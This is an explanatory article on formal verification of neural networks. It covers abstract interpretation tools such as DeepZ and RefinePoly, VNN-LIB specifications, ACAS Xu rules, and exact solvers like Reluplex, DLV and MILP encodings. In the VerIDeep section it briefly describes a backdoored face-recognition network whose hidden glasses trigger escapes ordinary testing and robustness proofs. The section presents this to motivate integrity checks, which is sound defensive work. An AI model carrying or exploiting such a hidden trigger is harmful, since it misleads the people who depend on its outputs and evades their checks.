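# Formal verification of neural networks with DeepZ, RefineZono, RefinePoly and VerIDeep

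## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to circuits, communication protocols and ordinary programs. More recently, researchers have adapted it to neural networks, the trained functions behind most image recognition and machine translation. They verify a network after training, when its parameters, the weights and biases that determine what it computes, are fixed. The aim is to prove a property of the network's outputs for every input in a given set.

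The idea of proving programs correct is about as old as programming. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine computed the factorial function. His proof relied on a definition of the factorial. People train networks for tasks such as recognising cats because nobody has a comparable definition of "picture of a cat", so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. Researchers instead verify narrower properties that they can write down. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Networks often lack this property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green.

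### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer first computes an affine map, y = Wx + b, in which every neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the products and adds its bias. The layer then applies an activation function to each neuron's result separately. In this field the function is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, the whole network would be a single affine map, because composing affine maps gives another affine map. ReLU's kink at zero lets the network represent functions that aren't affine, but it also makes proofs hard. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

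Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (2, 1), the first layer gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1. The second layer gives z₃ = 6 and z₄ = 0, because the incoming value of z₄ is −1. The scores are y₁ = 6 and y₂ = −12, so the label is class 1.

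That calculation tests one input. Tests cannot prove a claim about every input in a set that is too large to check exhaustively, and even small images produce such sets. The standard MNIST pictures of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the brightness range, and the computer stores 256 grey levels. Even a black pixel, which can only become lighter, then has 26 permitted values, so there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ permitted pictures. If brightness is a real number, as most of the theory assumes, there are infinitely many. Random sampling can estimate how often the network errs on these pictures, but it cannot rule out the rare errors that an attacker looks for.

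Testing is still useful. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that it requires far less computation than verification, so it can be used on networks that verification cannot handle. They use the word "verification" only for techniques that provably guarantee their results.

### The question and its possible answers

A neural network with fixed parameters computes a function f. Verifying the network means determining whether f(x) is in a set Y for every input x in a set X. The pair of X and Y is the specification. Computer scientists also call the condition on the inputs a precondition and the condition on the outputs a postcondition, terms from program verification.

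Local robustness has this form. X contains every input within a distance ε of one given input, and Y contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, must be positive for every rival and every input in X. A proof applies only to the neighbourhood of that one input.

A verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample, or stop undecided because its method is too imprecise or it runs out of time. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it once.

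In the small network, let x₁ range from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1. On this set, the formula for y₁ simplifies to 4x₁ − 2x₂, which ranges from 2 to 8. The claim "y₁ is at least 3 everywhere" is therefore false, and the input (1, 1), where y₁ = 2, is a counterexample. The claim "every input receives label 1" is true, because y₁ is at least 2 and y₂ is never positive.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every property that holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define completeness as never answering "unknown" and answering "false" only when there is a real violation, which is nearly equivalent. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. For safety, unsoundness is a much more serious defect than incompleteness, because an unsound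 verifier can certify a network that fails, while an incomplete one wastes effort and fails to certify some properties that hold.

Researchers give up completeness to reduce computation. In the example, the value entering the neuron z₄ is x₁ − 3x₂, which can be negative or positive over the chosen inputs. Such a neuron is called unstable. If no neuron is unstable, the network is a single affine map on X and simple properties are easy to check. Each unstable neuron can either output zero or pass its input through, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Clever solvers avoid checking most of these, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods skip the enumeration but leave some true properties undecided.

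Some methods aim to compute a number instead of a yes or no answer, such as the largest ε at which a given image keeps its label. A proof of robustness at ε = 0.02 gives a lower bound on this number, and a misclassified image at distance 0.05 gives an upper bound. The survey by Huang, Kroening and colleagues classifies these guarantees by whether they provide one bound or two, and by whether the two bounds converge as the computation continues. It also includes statistical guarantees, with a stated tolerance for error, for cases where a mathematical proof is too hard to obtain.

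### Abstract interpretation

DeepZ and much of the work that followed it are based on abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. Abstract interpretation computes with simple shapes that contain all reachable values, instead of the values themselves. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most practical and scalable approaches to certifying networks.

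An abstract element is a finite description of a possibly infinite set. The simplest is an interval [l, u], which represents every real number between l and u. The abstract domain is the family of available shapes, such as intervals or the zonotopes that DeepZ uses. Each operation in the network requires an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a shape containing the operation's inputs and returns a shape containing all its outputs. The returned shape may be larger than necessary, but it must include every output because any output left out could violate the property.

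The interval transformer for a weighted sum multiplies each incoming interval by its weight, swapping the ends where the weight is negative, then adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. The transformer for ReLU applies ReLU to both ends. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so a designer only has to prove the transformer for each type of operation sound to obtain a guarantee for a network of any depth, much as Turing proved his routine one instruction at a time.

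Pushing the set from the example, x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], through the small network gives these bounds:

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| z₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z₃ | [1, 9] | [2, 8] |
| z₄ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| y₁ | [1, 9] | [2, 8] |
| y₂ | [−21, −2] | [−18, −4] |

The last step, the containment check, determines whether the final shape lies entirely inside Y. For the property "every input receives label 1", it does. The bounds show that y₁ is at least 1 and y₂ is at most −2, so y₁ is greater than y₂ for all of the infinitely many inputs. The proof took about a dozen additions and multiplications.

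The property y₁ ≥ 1.5 always holds, because the true minimum of y₁ is 2. But the interval extends down to 1, so the containment check fails and the verdict is "undecided". Such a failure is not evidence against the network, since the part of the shape outside Y may contain no outputs the network can produce.

The lower bound of 1 for z₃ is loose because it combines the smallest z₁, which occurs only at the input (1, 0), with the smallest z₂, which occurs only at (1, 1). Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how neurons vary together. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. This imprecision accumulates over many layers, and the final bounds can become too wide to prove anything. Zonotopes and polyhedra keep some of the relations between neurons, which gives tighter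 bounds but takes more computation, and much of the history of these tools is a search for a good balance between the two.

### Two senses of "model checking"

Strictly, "model checking" means a specific method, though writers sometimes use the term for all of this. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe the method, for which they received the Turing Award, in *Model Checking*. An algorithm takes a finite graph of states and transitions and a formula in temporal logic, and determines by exhaustive search whether the graph satisfies the formula. Temporal logic formulas describe change over time, such as "two processes never enter their critical sections together" or "every request eventually gets a response". If the formula fails, most model checkers produce a trace, a sequence of states that leads to the fault. The main obstacle is state explosion, since n processes with m states each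 may have mⁿ states overall. Clarke's abstract for a NASA symposium, also titled *Model Checking*, extends the definition to infinite systems that have finite-state abstractions.

Model checking is poorly suited to feed-forward networks. The input passes through each layer once, so there is no ongoing behavior for a temporal property such as "eventually" to describe. The intermediate values are real numbers, so there is no finite list of states to search. Model-checking a network in the strict sense requires first building a transition system from it.

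*Model checking deep neural networks*, a 2025 review, tabulates twelve works, five of which turn the network into a finite-state machine. Three of those five concern recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and so have something like successive states. The other two concern binarised networks, whose weights take only the values +1 and −1. Another entry, FANNet+, represents a feed-forward network as a Kripke structure, the labelled state graph of classical model checking. The term "model checking" is now used broadly enough that the table also includes three works that model the network with interval arithmetic.

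In the loose sense, model checking covers any automatic proof about a network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write of "automated verification, also known as model checking" in an overview that is mostly about bounds and relaxations. DeepZ and RefineZono are model checkers only in this sense. They compute bounds on the values in each layer, but do not explore a state graph or evaluate a temporal formula. The difference matters because a user might expect every failure to come with a trace. When DeepZ fails to prove a property, the user gets bounds that are too wide and no faulty input to inspect.

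### Good behaviour and intact parameters

The discussion so far concerns whether a network with given parameters behaves as required. It is a separate question whether the deployed network has those parameters.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who trains a network and uploads it to a cloud company, which then uses it to answer queries. An intruder might alter the file in transit or in storage, or the company might substitute a compressed version to save money. The customer wants to know whether the parameters in use, θ′, equal the uploaded parameters, θ, but can only send inputs and read the outputs. The standard way to detect file tampering is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. This fails here because the customer would have to rely on the company to compute the hash, and a dishonest company can report whatever value the customer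 expects.

Ordinary test inputs may not reveal that a network has been tampered with. VerIDeep, by He and colleagues, describes a tampered face-recognition network that identifies people correctly in normal photographs but assigns one particular name to anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. Its method is to query the deployed network with sensitive samples, which are inputs constructed so that even small changes to the parameters show up in the outputs.

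The two questions have independent answers. Training may leave a network very fragile, and VerIDeep would detect no problem as long as the network was intact. A robustness proof might well succeed on the network with the hidden glasses rule, since tiny changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph do not add a pair of glasses. But a proof about θ protects the people who use the deployed system only if the system runs θ, so a careful operator would want a behavioural proof before the upload and an integrity check after it.

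VerIDeep, with a capital I and D, is the integrity check by He, Zhang and Lee. It can be confused with DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a different tool hosted on GitHub under the account name "verideep". *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, which searches a region around an image for changes that alter its label. DLV therefore addresses behaviour, and its installation notes, signed by Xiaowei Huang, do not mention tampering with parameters. A reader who sees "VeriDeep" without further explanation has to check which tool the writer means.

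| Tool | Question it answers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | Do all inputs in X give outputs in Y? | Abstract interpretation with zonotopes |
| RefineZono | Do all inputs in X give outputs in Y? | Zonotope bounds, tightened with integer and linear programs |
| DeepPoly | Do all inputs in X give outputs in Y? | Abstract interpretation with polyhedral bounds |
| RefinePoly | Do all inputs in X give outputs in Y? | Polyhedral bounds, tightened by treating neurons jointly |
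| DLV | Can a permitted change to this image alter its label? | Search of a discretised region with a logical solver |
| FANNet+ | Does the network meet its robustness and safety properties? | Model checking in the strict sense |
| VerIDeep | Are the deployed parameters the ones the customer uploaded? | Comparison of outputs on sensitive samples |

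## Which properties can be certified

A requirement usually starts as an ordinary sentence, such as "faint noise must not change the label". Before a tool can check it, someone has to translate it into a specification that defines the input set X and the output set Y with inequalities. This takes a few lines for some requirements, but there is no known way to do it for others.

### Writing the query

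Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a text format modelled on the input language of SMT solvers. Each query lists inequalities on numbered inputs and outputs, and the network is in a separate file. For the small network of the previous section, the query for "every input receives label 1" would contain 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ ≤ y₂.

The last inequality is the negation of the requirement. A VNN-LIB query can only express a search for an input that satisfies all the constraints, so the writer has to negate the requirement by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Any such input the tool finds is a counterexample, and the requirement holds if the tool proves that none exists.

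*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults in the first version of the VNN-LIB query format. That version had no formal syntax, so developers built solvers that accept incompatible variants, and a query could refer to only one network. The second version precisely defines the syntax and meaning of a query. It also lets a query refer to several networks, or several copies of the same one, which some of the properties below require.

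### Local robustness as a set of margins

The usual distance for local robustness is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) uses the ℓ∞ norm to define the neighbourhood of x₀ as the set X of inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. X is a box, because the condition is equivalent to x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε for every i. For an MNIST picture with 784 pixels, this gives 1,568 inequalities, two for each pixel.

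The output condition, that the correct class c has the highest score, is not a single linear inequality, but it breaks up into one margin inequality per rival j:

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every j ≠ c

The verifier can check each rival class separately. The network is robust at x₀ if and only if the minimum of each margin over X is positive. With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems over the same box.

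The last layer computes the scores by an affine map, so the margin between two scores is also an affine function of that layer's inputs, and the verifier can treat it as one more output neuron. Bounding this neuron directly often gives a tighter result than bounding the scores separately. Suppose the correct class has score 2z + 1 and another class has score 2z, with z between 0 and 5. The margin is always 1, but the separate ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap, so they don't show that the correct class always scores higher.

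In the small network, the box around (1.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.5 is the input set used before, and the margin is y₁ − y₂ = 3z₃ + z₄. The interval bounds z₃ ≥ 1 and z₄ ≥ 0 imply that the margin is at least 3, which proves robustness. The true minimum margin is 6, at the input (1, 1).

The negation of "the correct class beats all nine rival classes" is "at least one rival does as well or better", so the query must join the nine reversed inequalities with "or". Joining them with "and" would search for an image on which all nine rivals match or beat the correct class at once. Even a fragile network may have no such image, in which case the tool would correctly report that none exists, but this would not show that the network is robust.

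### Rules for collision avoidance

Local robustness is a substitute for a fuller description of correct behaviour. Engineers can often write one when the inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for much avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

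Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to it, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory. The system selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

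Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. Lemesle and colleagues give its numbers, with distance in feet and speed in feet per second:

- inputs: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder speed ≤ 60
- output: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500

This rule covers a whole region of flight situations and needs no example input at its centre. Similarly, properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and property 5 requires "strong right" when it is near and approaching from the left. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Vertical separation is not an input to any network, so property 7 captures that condition through the network it applies to.

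Property 2 is precise but stricter than the system needs. Under conditions similar to those of property 1, it requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result. They explain that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

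### Rotation and pixel displacement

Small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of a tilted camera. If R_φ(x₀) is the picture x₀ rotated by the angle φ, robustness to rotation by up to 10 degrees uses the input set

X = { R_φ(x₀) : −10° ≤ φ ≤ 10° }

Only the rotation angle φ varies, so this set is a curve in the space of pictures. The L∞ box that encloses it is far too big, because rotating a digit can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of 1, and a box with ε = 1 contains every possible picture. A verifier needs a tighter shape, such as one that keeps each pixel between two linear functions of φ.

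Another kind of change moves the pixels by small amounts without a single rule for the whole picture. Each pixel p receives a displacement vector v_p, and two numbers limit the distortion:

- ‖v_p‖ ≤ δ for every pixel, so that no pixel moves far
- ‖v_p − v_q‖ ≤ γ for neighbouring pixels p and q, so that the distortion is smooth

ETH Zurich's software package *ERAN* contains DeepZ, DeepPoly and their refinements. Its documentation gives an example with δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. Without the limit γ, neighbouring pixels could move in opposite directions, which physical distortions rarely cause.

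### Fairness and numerical outputs

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results. In the simplest version, two loan applicants who differ only in a protected feature, such as sex, must get the same decision:

if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every unprotected feature i, then label(x) = label(x′)

A property that compares two runs of the network does not fit the pattern of one input and one output. It can be made to fit by treating the pair (x, x′) as a single input to two copies of the network. Equalities between x and x′ then become linear constraints on that input. Until now, users had to merge the copies into one file, which Roy and colleagues argue stops solvers from sharing bounds between the copies.

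Group fairness is harder to express. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe it as a match between the demographics of the people who receive a given classification and those of the whole population. Whether these match depends on how common each kind of applicant is, which a condition on every input in X does not capture.

Regression networks output a quantity instead of a label, so the natural requirement is a limit on how much that quantity may change: |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ t for every x in X, which is two linear inequalities. The property can also be an absolute limit on the output. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses a toy network with six inputs, including the aircraft's weight, its speed and the slope of the runway. The network estimates the braking distance D,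 and the system advises landing only if D is below 2,500, the length of the runway. To certify landing for all inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier must prove D < 2,500. Interval arithmetic bounds D between 0 and about 5,586, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

### Support in ERAN

ERAN's four main analyses differ in the properties they accept. The table follows ETH Zurich's documentation except in its last two rows, which come from *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022), the paper describing the method behind the current RefinePoly.

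| Property | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Local robustness in the L∞ norm | DeepZ, RefineZono, DeepPoly, RefinePoly |
| Robustness on an input set given as a zonotope | DeepZ, RefineZono |
| ACAS Xu rules | DeepZ in the worked example |
| Rotation and other geometric changes | Available, with no analysis named |
| Pixel displacement | DeepPoly, RefinePoly |
| Individual fairness | RefinePoly's method, in principle |
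| Output bounds in regression | RefinePoly's method, on a driving network with over 100,000 neurons |

Müller and colleagues state that their method accepts any specification whose input and output conditions form convex polyhedra. A convex polyhedron is a region described by a finite list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Boxes and zonotopes are special cases of convex polyhedra.

Some requirements must be split before they can be written as lists of linear inequalities. Property 8 of ACAS Xu requires one particular network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". The network violates it if one of the other three advisories has the best score, so the verifier can run three searches, each with its own list of inequalities. Curved sets such as the rotations must first be enclosed in a polyhedron, which also includes some pictures that no rotation produces.

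### Requirements without a specification

"The network recognises pedestrians" cannot yet be certified because nobody can write down which pictures belong in the input set X. Lemesle and colleagues suggest that simulators or image generators may eventually help. A simulator can define a set of pictures through parameters such as a figure's position and height, and the proof would then cover the pedestrians the simulator can draw.

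If a second network decides which pictures belong in X, the proof would establish only that the two networks agree, and the second might make the same mistakes as the first.

A further difficulty with "the model is honest" is that honesty depends on whether the words match what the speaker believes, so the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and a lie from another. No set Y of permitted outputs can capture this, since the outputs may be identical in the two cases. The specification would have to relate the output to something inside the network that represents belief. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query refer to hidden layers, but there is no agreed definition of what a model believes in terms of the numbers in those layers.

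Dolcetti and colleagues observe that generating text and images differs so much from classification that it is harder even to identify the properties worth proving. They mention one property that carries over from classification, which is that similar prompts should produce similar content. Proving it would show that a model's answers are stable, but they could still be wrong.

### What a local certificate leaves out

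The same limitation applies to image classifiers. A network that labels a picture of a cat "dog" throughout the box is locally robust there, even though the label is wrong. Evaluations therefore count only pictures that the network classifies correctly, and ERAN checks the label before it starts a robustness analysis. Both steps require a person to have labelled the picture, and nobody has labelled the new pictures a deployed system will receive.

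Future pictures also lie outside the certified boxes. A certified accuracy of 90% on a test set is good evidence that the network is robust on similar pictures, but it does not guarantee robustness on any particular new one. A certificate for one kind of change does not carry over to another, so a network certified at ε = 0.1 may fail when someone tilts the same picture by five degrees.

The ACAS Xu rules don't depend on example pictures, but each concerns a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in between. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Such a proof has to include a model of the aircraft as well as the network.

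### Where narrow guarantees are enough

These gaps matter much less when the input space is small and someone has already specified the right answer everywhere in it. ACAS Xu comes close to this case because its original table serves as the specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables to build a collision-avoidance component that combines a network with a short list of corrections. The list stores every situation in which the network disagrees with the table. In flight, the system checks the list first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

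An earlier version of this design, summarised by Christensen and colleagues, relied on formal verification. Its developers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining situations into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They ran DeepPoly on every box to check that the network's possible advisories agreed with the table, and passed the undecided boxes to slower exact solvers. They added any box without a proof to the list of corrections. An incomplete verifier does no harm here, because a failed proof only uses some memory.

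The 2026 version replaces the proofs with a check of every point on the table's grid. In the best configurations, the network alone is right on at least 97% of the points, and the list corrects the rest. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Its guarantee covers only the grid points, but most real measurements fall in the continuous space between them, which the earlier version's boxes also covered. Both 2026 systems are open-source prototypes, and the full specifications have up to ten thousand times as many states.

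The case supports narrow guarantees, but it depends on having a complete table of right answers. Few applications of neural networks have such a table, and an engineer who has one often needs a network only to save memory.

### Standards and aviation guidance

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. It covers four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft when voting on it closed on 28 April 2026.

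European aviation rules for AI are still being developed. On 10 November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that contains what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA also drafts technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The latest, Proposed Issue 03, appeared on 3 June 2026 and extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

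EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the evidence for an AI system should include robustness testing, and that authorities should ask how the applicant verified the model's robustness. Formal proof is one way to verify it. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, in which the agency concluded that formal methods can help meet its objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project tested these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground, and found that the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

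ED-324, the industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, is also a draft. The EUROCAE working group responsible for it, WG-114, lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

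## Exact checking with logical and integer solvers

An exact verifier encodes the network as constraints, adds them to the query's inequalities, and searches for values that satisfy them all. Because the query negates the property, the property holds exactly when there is no solution.

### From a network to constraints

Each ReLU neuron gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations relate the input to the previous layer, and solvers handle those efficiently. The ReLU is harder to handle because it is a choice between two linear cases. Either the neuron is active and passes on an input that is zero or more, or it is inactive and outputs zero for an input that is zero or less. Once the solver has fixed this choice for every neuron, only a linear program (LP) remains.

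In the small network from the first section, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the only unstable neuron is z₄, which receives x₁ − 3x₂. The margin 3z₃ + z₄ therefore has two possible formulas:

- If x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 13x₁ − 9x₂, and its minimum is 10, at (1, 1/3).
- If x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 12x₁ − 6x₂, and its minimum is 6, at (1, 1).

The exact minimum is the smaller of the two, 6, whereas interval arithmetic could prove only a lower bound of 3. Another unstable neuron would split both cases and give four linear programs. If all 300 ReLU neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these cannot occur for any input, but the solver has to determine which.

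### What NP-completeness means here

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if there is a quick way to check a proposed solution, which here means running the network on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

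The proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up its n clauses, and the specification requires the sum to be n. An input that meets the specification is then a solution of the formula.

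The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, which linear inequalities alone cannot enforce. The paper adds extra neurons to enforce it, but as printed they also allow x = 0.5. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½ fixes this, because the sum is the distance between x and ½, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

Every exact verifier therefore needs more than polynomial time on some networks, unless P = NP. A counterexample to a property is short and easy to check, but no known method gives a short, easily checked proof for every property that holds.

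We can infer much less from the hardness proof about the networks that people actually train. The proof uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas, which look nothing like image classifiers, and a worst case need not be typical. When Katz and colleagues ran their solver on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLU neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

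### Reluplex: repairing a provisional solution

An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. A general-purpose solver treats each ReLU as an "or" and enumerates the cases, while Reluplex delays this enumeration as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a provisional value for every variable. These values satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm repairs these violations one at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex also allows a ReLU neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function, and repairs these inconsistencies in the same way.

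The paper's example network has one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and it outputs h₁ + h₂. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal h₁ + h₂, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The value entering the first neuron is still 0, which no longer matches h₁. The solver raises it to 0.5.
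4. That value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The value entering the second neuron becomes −0.5. Its output h₂ is 0, as it should be, and the search ends.

The solver found a solution without splitting on either neuron. It splits only when it has repaired the same neuron five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable. If a lower bound rises above an upper bound, the current combination of cases is impossible, and the solver works out which earlier split caused the conflict. For example, if a contradiction found after the eighth split stems from the fifth, the solver can undo the last three at once.

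This made a large difference on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. With four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five, which all required case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

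The full ACAS Xu rules were much harder. Reluplex took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove property 1, on distant and slow intruders, for 41 networks. It timed out on the other four networks and on property 7. The size of the input region also greatly affects the running time. For one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks.

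### DLV: searching a grid layer by layer

Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, also uses an SMT solver, but it explores a region through a finite set of points. The user chooses a region around an image and a set of manipulations, small steps such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed amount. DLV applies one step after another until it leaves the region, and checks whether the label changes along the way. It can start from the pixels or from the values in a hidden layer, and then continues into deeper layers with finer steps.

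A toy network with two inputs, which separates points above a curve from those below, shows why the finer steps matter. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), steps of size 1 give a grid of nine points with the same label, although the region between them includes points with the other label. DLV therefore detects no change at the input layer. In the first hidden layer, it computes new steps, and one of them, mapped back to the inputs, gives a point on the other side of the curve.

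The search is exhaustive only if it tries every permitted step from every point it reaches, the boxes spanned by these steps together cover the whole region, and each step is minimal. A step is minimal if its two endpoints have different labels whenever the label changes anywhere inside its box. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the entire region is safe if the search finds no change of label.

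They also acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. For pixels, a single grey level is a natural substitute because images store brightness in whole numbers, but hidden layers have no such grid. A result carries from one layer to the next only if the finer steps can reproduce every coarser one. DLV checks this only approximately because the exact check leads to steps too small to be practical.

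Katz and colleagues objected that DLV's "safe" verdict depends on the assumption that finitely many points represent an infinite region. Huang and colleagues doubted that a solver demonstrated on 300 ReLU neurons would scale to practical networks, such as their own MNIST network, which had 630,016. But DLV handled such networks by examining only part of them. On MNIST it varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it reported one picture of a street sign as safe after considering 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. Changes to the remaining values could still alter the label, so this verdict is far weaker than a proof of local robustness.

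### Integer programming and the value of tight bounds

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) turns the choice between active and inactive into a number. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose the entering value x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Then y = max(0, x) is equivalent to these constraints:

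- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The constraint with l becomes y ≤ x − l, which y = 0 satisfies because x − l is never negative. If a = 1, the constraint with l becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because either y = x or y = 0 holds throughout the region.

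A MILP solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise, the solver may have to set some a to 0 and then to 1, solve both linear programs, and repeat this for other neurons.

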